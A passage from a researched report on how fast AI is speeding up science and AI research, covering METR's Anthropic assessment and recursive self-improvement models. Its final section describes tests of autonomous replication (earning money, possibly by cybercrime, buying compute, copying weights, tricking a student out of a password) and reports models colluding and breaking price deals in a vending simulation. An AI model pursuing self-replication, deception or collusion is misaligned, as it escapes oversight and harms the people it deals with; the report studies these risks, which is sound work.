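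These results are weak evidence about trained scientists, who can recognise a bad suggestion and already have the manual skills. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. It is still a useful warning against relying on written tests of laboratory knowledge, on which the same models had outscored experts.

### Discoveries and disputes over who made them

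Developers prefer to cite discoveries. In spring 2026, Anthropic formed a biology research group with its own laboratory, and on 23 September it announced the group's first result in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Anthropic's biologists had asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent found a repeating pattern beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing.

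In 21 hours, about 950 AI agents picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most interesting, according to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News. Anthropic said such an analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks to months. If every agent ran throughout, the search used about 20,000 hours of agent work, equal to ten working years for one person. The speed came from running many agents at once, which helps far more with a database search than with an experiment on slow-growing cells.

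Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do. Amodei wrote that Anthropic suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, but Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the preliminary results did not demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's announcement. The work had not been peer reviewed.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that he had also been sharing that research with Claude. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says that he first found the enzymes in 2022, that his group identified the RNA molecules linked to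 them more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, and that he uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper about them. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. Both accounts could be true, since two groups searching similar data can find the same thing. But outsiders can't check what went into the training, which was also a problem with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

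Even on Anthropic's account, the case supports only a modest claim about speed. Claude shortened the search for candidates, but the slower job of working out what the enzymes do had barely begun. Researchers noticed CRISPR as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA in the 1980s, and it became a gene-editing tool only in 2012. Amodei treats such delays as evidence that better researchers could have moved much faster. The new enzymes will be a fair test of that view if they prove useful.

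In 2025, two AI systems proposed hypotheses that earlier research had partly anticipated. Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose and criticise hypotheses, took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had spent years reaching the same answer and had not yet published it. However, the team had given the system one of its earlier papers, which contained an important part of the idea. Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, proposed using ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, to treat dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People carried out the experiments, which gave encouraging results in cells, but scientists had already suggested drugs of the same type for macular degeneration.

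In both cases the system found a good idea close to what experts already knew. Finding such ideas can save a laboratory months of work, but it is weaker evidence that AI can supply the rare new techniques that Amodei's forecast depends on.

### Laboratories run by AI

An AI system that could run experiments might shorten the slow steps directly. Human scientists still do all of the laboratory work at Anthropic's lab, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). The Insider reports that Anthropic is studying whether AI can control laboratory robots with little human help.

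By February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper way to make a protein without living cells. The model designed batches of chemical mixtures, robots tested them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After about 36,000 mixtures, the companies reported that the protein cost 40% less to produce. People still had to prepare and load materials. The task was also unusually well suited to this approach, since a machine could measure the yield of each mixture within hours and the companies tested only one protein.

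The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory shows why people still need to check results that software has interpreted. In 2023, its developers reported that the robotic laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that it had made none. The automated analysis had misinterpreted X-ray measurements, and many of the products were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the analysis allowed for.

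Automation also needs equipment for each kind of experiment. An automated laboratory built to mix liquids can't operate on mice or recruit patients, so progress will probably come first in fields where most of the work is small, similar experiments.

### Drugs and materials after the design stage

AI-designed drugs have been in human trials long enough to provide some evidence about the whole development process. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres in lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20.

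Those two groups had 18 and 17 patients, and the uncertainty ranges around the averages overlapped. The trial was designed mainly to test safety, so only a larger and longer trial can establish whether the drug works. The timetable also fits the bottleneck argument. Insilico says it needed about 18 months to get from a target to a molecule ready for preclinical testing, and the results in patients came out more than four years after that.

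Other drugs have had mixed results. Recursion Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to analyse images of cells, dropped its leading candidate, REC-994, in May 2025 after longer-term data did not confirm early signs of benefit. Takeda reported in December 2025 that its psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, had succeeded in two large final-stage trials. But the drug's designers relied heavily on physics-based simulation, so AI's share of the credit is debatable.

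A 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues provides better evidence than the results of any single drug. They found that molecules discovered with AI succeeded in 80 to 90% of phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, where researchers first see whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, close to the usual rate. The phase 2 figure is based on only about ten drugs, all designed with tools older than today's models. The pattern suggests that AI had become good at designing safe molecules but was no better than people at choosing which biological process to target. Most drugs fail because that choice was wrong, so improving it would help medicine more than designing molecules faster.

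In materials science, Google DeepMind announced in 2023 that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them likely to be stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. A computer can predict whether a crystal is stable far more easily than whether anyone can make it or would want it, so the number of predicted crystals measures only the part of the work that was already becoming easier.

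### Counting papers

Studies of whole fields mostly count papers, because databases record them. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports that the annual number of papers mentioning AI in the *Nature* journals rose more than seventyfold between 2015 and 2025, to over 16,000. The count doesn't show what the AI contributed.

The largest study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), covers 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025. It reported that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't and receive 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who use AI lead their first project 1.37 years sooner.

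Scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive already, or may work in better-funded laboratories. The advantage persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Scientists who write more papers also have more chances to write one that uses AI and be counted as adopters, which may exaggerate the advantage. Most of the data come from decades when AI in science meant older methods such as image classifiers, so the findings are a poor guide to the effects of language models.

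Hao and colleagues also found that papers using AI covered a narrower range of topics, which is a drawback. They used a language model to map papers so that those on similar topics lay close together, then measured how far samples of papers spread out. AI papers spread 4.63% less than other papers. Papers that cited the same AI work were also 22% less likely to engage with one another. Research that uses AI tends to concentrate where data are plentiful, and the study suggests that AI automates established fields more than it opens new ones. But fewer than 1% of the papers used AI, so the 4.63% figure compares AI papers with others and does not show that science as a whole has narrowed by that amount.

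Research can also improve without producing more papers. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) defined creative papers as those that are both novel and heavily cited. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth on this measure. Because the study needed ten years of citations for each paper, it mostly covers AI from before about 2015. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) found a similar association for research that combines AI with supercomputers, though well-funded groups are more likely to have access to supercomputers.

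### What language models did to output

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied the effects of systems like ChatGPT using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) up to June 2024. A detector flagged abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write, and the researchers counted each author as an adopter from their first flagged paper. Compared with similar authors who had no flagged papers, adopters then posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing), 52.9% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% more on SSRN (social science). The increases were generally larger for scientists likely to be writing in a second language.

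More papers did not mean more good ones. Papers with complex prose were more likely to be published in a reviewed journal or conference if people had written them without AI, but less likely if AI had assisted. Reviewers can therefore no longer use polished writing as a rough sign of careful work.

The size of the increase is also in dispute. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that the method of dating adoption can produce a false increase. Suppose an author posts one paper a month on average, and a useless detector flags 20% of papers at random. The month before the first flag can't contain a flagged paper, so it tends to have fewer papers, averaging 0.8 under a standard model of random output. Later months average 1, an apparent rise of 25% although the author's underlying rate hasn't changed. In general, the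 false rise is 1/(1 − *p*) − 1, where *p* is the share of papers flagged.

Renault and colleagues repeated the analysis with flags that could not reveal AI use. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied with methods designed to remove the false rise. Converted into percentages, the main estimates are:

| Test on preprint data | Apparent rise in output |
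|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues' replication, with an AI detector | 43% |
| Flagging abstracts that contain "data", "paper" or "find" | 45% |
| Flagging papers at random | 35% |
| AI detector applied to years before ChatGPT | 12% |
| Reply: rise beyond that from random flags at a matched rate | 13% to 20% |
| Reply: control group that includes later adopters | 7% |

Searching for the word "data" produced as large a rise as using the AI detector, so the original 36% can't be taken at face value. The reply gives good reasons to think that some association remains. Its last estimate is probably too low, because the control group includes people who would soon benefit from AI themselves. A real association of roughly 7 to 20% seems reasonable, though Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused it. The data end before reasoning models appeared, so the effect on the number of papers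 could be much larger now.

### The study that MIT disowned

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, posted a study of more than 1,000 researchers at a materials company. He claimed that teams with AI discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot*. For a few months, the paper seemed to fill a gap left by the studies above, with results from an industrial laboratory that extended from the discovery of materials to finished products.

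In May 2025, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked arXiv to withdraw the paper and contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where Toner-Rodgers had submitted it. Toner-Rodgers is no longer at the university. MIT's review was confidential, so the statement doesn't explain what was wrong with the data.

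By then, *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* had covered the findings, and the economists David Autor and Daron Acemoglu had praised the paper, according to Futurism. Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a March 2025 Congressional Research Service report on AI and work among its sources. Any estimate of AI's effect on science that relied on the 44% figure now needs another basis, and no study of similar scope has replaced the paper. The unreliable data also can't show that AI failed to help.

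### Fields with a measured change in results

The rate of results has changed most clearly in mathematics, where people and AI systems took about two months to solve a quarter of Epoch's selected Erdős conjectures. The jump in structural biology came earlier. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaFold database grew to more than 200 million predicted protein shapes, while laboratories had worked out roughly 200,000 over half a century. The predictions vary in accuracy, but biologists use them every day. Weather forecasting has also improved, and forecasts are easy to check against the actual weather a few days later. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model that beat its physics-based one by up to 20% on some measures.

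In each of these fields, AI took over a task with plentiful data or a quick way to check the answer. The number of known protein shapes has increased a thousandfold without a comparable increase in treatments, because a protein's shape is only one of many things drug developers need to know.

No comparable measurement exists for medicine, chemistry or materials science as a whole. AI could be helping these fields without visibly speeding them up. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* cites evidence that research productivity has been falling across most fields, so AI might be preventing a slowdown. To detect that, researchers would need a good estimate of how fast a field would have moved without AI.

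Drug approvals will also be slow to show any effect from AI. American regulators approved 55 new drugs in 2023 and 50 in 2024, but developers had started work on most of them long before current AI existed. A drug designed from 2026 onward would normally reach patients in the mid-2030s at the earliest, near the end of the period in which Amodei expects cures for most major diseases. Phase 2 success rates could show an improvement several years sooner, if developers publish their failures too.

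## How far AI is speeding up AI research

Most experiments in AI research are programs that run on a company's own computers, often for hours or days. AI could therefore speed up this field long before it speeds up medicine, where researchers have to recruit patients and grow cells. AI research also matters more to forecasters than any other field, because a better way of training models can improve their ability to hack, do mathematics and plan experiments all at once. If progress at AI companies doubled in speed, abilities that forecasters expected in ten years would arrive in five.

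### When faster research would keep getting faster

AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. Forecasters call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement. But research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Whether progress explodes depends on which effect is stronger, as World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains.

Suppose AI does all the research, and each generation of models can do twice as much research per month as the one before. If each generation takes 1.5 times as much research to build as the last, it takes 1.5/2, or 75%, as long to arrive. When the first generation takes 12 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that less than 7. Any number of generations would fit within 48 months, since 12/(1 − 0.75) = 48, though in practice a shortage of chips or data would prevent this. If each generation instead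 takes 2.5 times as much research as the last, it takes 25% longer to arrive, and progress slows even though AI does all the work.

A simple general version of the model is

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

where *A* is the amount of research AI can do and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* describes how much progress speeds up when more research goes into it, and *β* describes how quickly research gets harder. Progress keeps accelerating by itself only if *λ* is greater than *β*. In the example *λ* is 1, while *β* is about 0.58 in the fast case (log₂ 1.5) and 1.32 in the slow one (log₂ 2.5).

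*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists, presents a series of simple models of the loop. According to METR's summary, the paper examines whether the feedback could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham explain that they study the loop to forecast what AI systems will be able to do. AI capabilities have already grown rapidly for five years, and the two economists want to know whether to expect that growth to accelerate.

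Rapid progress alone doesn't show how much AI is speeding up AI research, because companies also keep adding researchers and computing power. The world's stock of computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Epoch AI figures cited by World Commerce Review. AI assistance could also double the pace of research once without raising it further. To judge whether better AI keeps accelerating the research that improves it, an outsider needs to know whether progress has sped up, how much of the change came from AI, and whether the effect is still growing.

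### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, the use of AI and the computing power used to train models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

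METR bases its estimate that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 on AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's AECI scores rose about as much in one year as they had between October 2023 and October 2025.

| Estimate of Anthropic's pace | Multiple of the earlier rate |
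|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |

The 95% interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for uncertainty about METR's choice of analysis. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, the lowest of which would mean that progress had barely sped up. METR's overall judgement also draws on its interviews and on non-public internal data. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, though METR says the team still disagreed considerably.

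The result of 1.4 for all developers is harder to interpret. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case part of its apparent acceleration is only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, so 1.4 deserves as much weight as 1.9.

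Some of the measured acceleration also depends on models that outsiders can't test. The system card for Haiku 5.5, the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks, gave an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these finished training between July and October. thezvi notes that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise a steady trend. A measurement of research should include unreleased models, since a company makes its progress before customers see it, but including them makes the most recent part of the trend the hardest to check.

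METR names two more reasons why it might be overestimating the acceleration. AECI consists mainly of well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can mark, and progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. That concern is reasonable, but the industry as a whole was not slow in that period. Reasoning models arrived then, and Epoch AI says they apparently caused the acceleration in its own metrics.

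The estimate may also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that AECI had at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence under terms that let it remove any non-public information. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

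METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. This is more cautious than thezvi's reading of the assessment, which is that the hidden evidence is stronger than the published evidence. METR's staff also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

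Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment appeared, and the claim that it is improving its products twice as fast may appeal to investors. METR had no such interest, and its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, because research usually has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. People deserve somewhat more trust when the data changed their minds, though the public still has to take METR's word for much of the case.

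### How much of the gain comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times its old one, AI would account for 72 of the 90 percentage points gained, and without AI the pace would have reached about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

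METR is confident that the acceleration was not caused by Anthropic spending more on training, the most obvious rival explanation. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain a faster pace only if its growth had sped up. METR had access to Anthropic's training compute figures and ruled that out.

Researchers also need computing power for the many smaller experiments in which they try out ideas, and METR's finding about training does not cover those. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have argued that spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's gain. Tadepalli (2026) develops a similar argument in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, which gives Anthropic a strong incentive to provide them with more computing power. Accounting for this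 extra computing power, he estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

Tadepalli illustrates the argument with a model from Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If AI doubles the amount of labour and computing power stays the same, progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55). If the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast. To double the pace without extra compute, AI would have to multiply labour by about 3.5 (2^(1/0.55)). A benchmark index shows the same doubling whether or not the company added compute.

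The model also helps explain Tadepalli's estimate. If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli says his main conclusion doesn't depend on this equation. It does depend on how much Anthropic increased its research compute beyond the earlier trend, and an incentive to increase it is weaker evidence than a figure from the company's accounts.

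Tadepalli is probably right that METR's 80% overstates AI's contribution if the extra computers are counted separately. But if Anthropic bought them because AI had made its researchers more productive, some of their effect is an indirect result of AI. That indirect effect matters for estimating how fast Anthropic would now be moving if AI had never helped, but it should be counted separately when judging whether the loop can sustain itself, because chips cost money and take time to make. On Tadepalli's account, governments could therefore slow the loop by restricting research compute, and he concludes that this favours rules that do so.

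### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures than METR. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

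Individual gains can mislead even when people report them honestly. METR (2026) surveyed AI users and asked separately how much longer the same tasks would take without AI (speed) and how much more useful their work is to the team with AI (value). Speed can rise much more than value if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who asks an agent for 20 extra charts may save two days compared with drawing them by hand, but she might never have drawn them, and her team may need only one.

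METR had raised related doubts in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing (METR, 2026). After an earlier survey suggested a fourfold productivity gain, Redwood Research asked Anthropic, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, to disclose the survey question and how long people had spent answering it.

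Greenblatt's model gives a rough check on the polls. If labour became 12 times as productive and research compute stayed the same, progress would speed up by 12^0.55, or almost four times. METR's figure of 1.9 corresponds to labour only about 3.2 times as productive. Some of the difference arises because the polls describe October 2026, while METR's figure averages a whole year in which the models were improving. Even so, the benchmark data do not support a 12-fold gain for the company as a whole.

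Counts of code can also overstate how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to directing agents that write whole files. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

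### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though still under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure would be too high if the models tend to overrate their own role.

The trend is striking, but two data points are a weak basis for a forecast. A straight line through them reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% about a year later. An S-shaped curve, which is more usual when a share rises from near zero, passes 50% in October 2026 and 90% by February 2027. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extended Anthropic's data and projected slower progress than that curve. In his projection, Claude leads the research by mid-2027, and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year.

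The share of work AI does is also different from how much it speeds up research. By the bottleneck formula, AI that did 26% of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged would make research only 1.35 times as fast. If Anthropic's pace has really doubled, most of the gain must come from other sources, including AI's help with work that people still lead. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about AI speeding up research mainly by assisting people. METR also concluded, in McCandlish's summary, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

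### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

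Anthropic's public risk report of August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a private version, which was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was slightly under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

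In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

By early November, Anthropic had stated in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra believes Anthropic has already met the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

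Her reading is plausible, but both conditions are open to dispute. METR compared the current pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in that period, twice that pace might not be twice its fastest earlier pace. Tadepalli's argument about research compute bears on the other condition. The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so no analysis of AECI can determine whether Anthropic is above or below two. A company that intends to act on such a threshold would do better to act before its central estimate reaches it.

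McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to state exactly. On 5 November he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stood relative to the policy.

### AI systems that do research alone

Tests of AI working without human researchers give mixed results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished projects meant for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the projects ended similarly.

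Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach. But they were unusually well placed to judge the work, because they had spent months on the same question and knew how a plausible answer could be wrong.

Automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that try to make other models behave as their developers intend, did much better in August. They reported mitigating all ten of the failures they worked on. A mitigation reduces a failure but doesn't necessarily remove its cause, so this result doesn't mean the agents solved ten research problems.

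The difference is most likely due to how well each task was defined. An agent correcting a known failure can change the training, test the model again and see whether the failure has become rarer. Current models work well with such fast feedback. An agent with an open question has to decide what would count as an answer, which experiments would be convincing and whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake in the code. It has no score to show whether it has made these choices well, and it can run an experiment without error even when it has chosen the wrong one.

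Systems that write whole papers fall between these cases. Staff at the Japanese company Sakana AI selected three papers written by its AI Scientist-v2 and submitted them to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2025. Reviewers scored one highly enough for acceptance. A reviewer spends hours on a paper and mostly has to trust that the experiments happened as described, whereas the authors in the study by Kirgis and colleagues knew the problem in depth. A paper can therefore pass review even if experts in the problem would not accept it as a contribution.

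These results are compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers have found that agents can speed up a team that supervises them even if the agents do poorly alone, so the first large gains in speed can come well before AI can replace a research team.

### Whether the acceleration will compound

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outside readers can't tell how close any bottleneck is.

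Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In the simple model of the loop, compounding requires each improvement in AI to add more to research than the next improvement requires, and a single doubling of the pace doesn't establish that. Anthropic's pace could have doubled because AI took over the easier half of the work. The remaining half would then limit further gains until AI learned to do it too. The poor results on open-ended research suggest that some of the remaining work is hard for current models.

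But the models of late 2026 are better than those Kirgis and colleagues tested, and METR found that some growth rates had risen again, as would happen early in compounding. If AI assistance has raised the pace only once, Anthropic should make about as much progress between October 2026 and October 2027 as it would have made in two years at its old rate. If the gain compounds, Anthropic should make clearly more progress than that without a matching increase in the growth of its research compute.

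## Whether AI systems can obtain money, computing power and copies of themselves

The claim about resource acquisition concerns AI systems that support themselves, which would have to obtain money and computing power, copy themselves, stay running and grow. By contrast, the agents that speed up research at Anthropic run on computers that Anthropic pays for.

An AI company could become rich without its models controlling any of the money. Customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic tens of billions of dollars a year, and the companies' managers decide how much of it to spend on more computers.

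### The 2023 tests

METR, then called ARC Evals, ran some of the first tests of these abilities. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes what a self-supporting system would have to do. It would make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and buy computing power with it. It would install its own weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) and its harness on new machines, and try something else when a plan failed. The definition doesn't require the system to escape from its developer, because weights can also leak, and some developers publish them.

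Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents, three built on GPT-4 and one on Claude, on 12 tasks that the researchers considered easier than surviving in the real world. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one of the hardest, an agent had to trick a consenting student into giving up a university password, but it researched a different person with the same name. Agents also often failed to open accounts with ordinary web services such as email providers.

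Those models are long out of date, but the steps are still a useful way to organise the evidence.

### Running a shop

Running a small shop is one of the simplest honest ways to earn money, and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, tests models on a simulated one called Vending-Bench. In the second version, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Some suppliers are hostile, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

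Andon Labs has also made models compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, or about $31 a day over the simulated year.

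Real customers were harder to deal with. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claude announced that it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days.

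The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools for tracking stock, customers and suppliers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks at a loss became rare and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to making the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds.

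People still stocked the shop's shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals, including a contract for onions that would have broken a 1958 US law. The shopkeeper had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to approve each purchase. The second phase is therefore evidence that an AI system can manage a business that people support and protect.

Staff persistently sought free goods from the system, and swindlers would be worse. Anthropic also lent it to the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, where reporters tried to make it fail. Futurism reported that the agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and soon went broke. An AI system that had to support itself would face people trying to exploit it, with nobody to step in.

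Andon Labs has since opened a full-sized shop in San Francisco, with an agent called Luna in charge of products, prices and human staff. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, obtained the permits and gave Luna a $100,000 budget. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports a loss of about $13,000 so far. But one of the founders said in April that the shop was making a profit, according to *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026). Both could be true if he meant recent trading and the loss included opening costs, but no published accounts show whether this is so. There appears to be no audited case of an AI agent earning a profit without human help.

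### Whether freelance work would cover its costs

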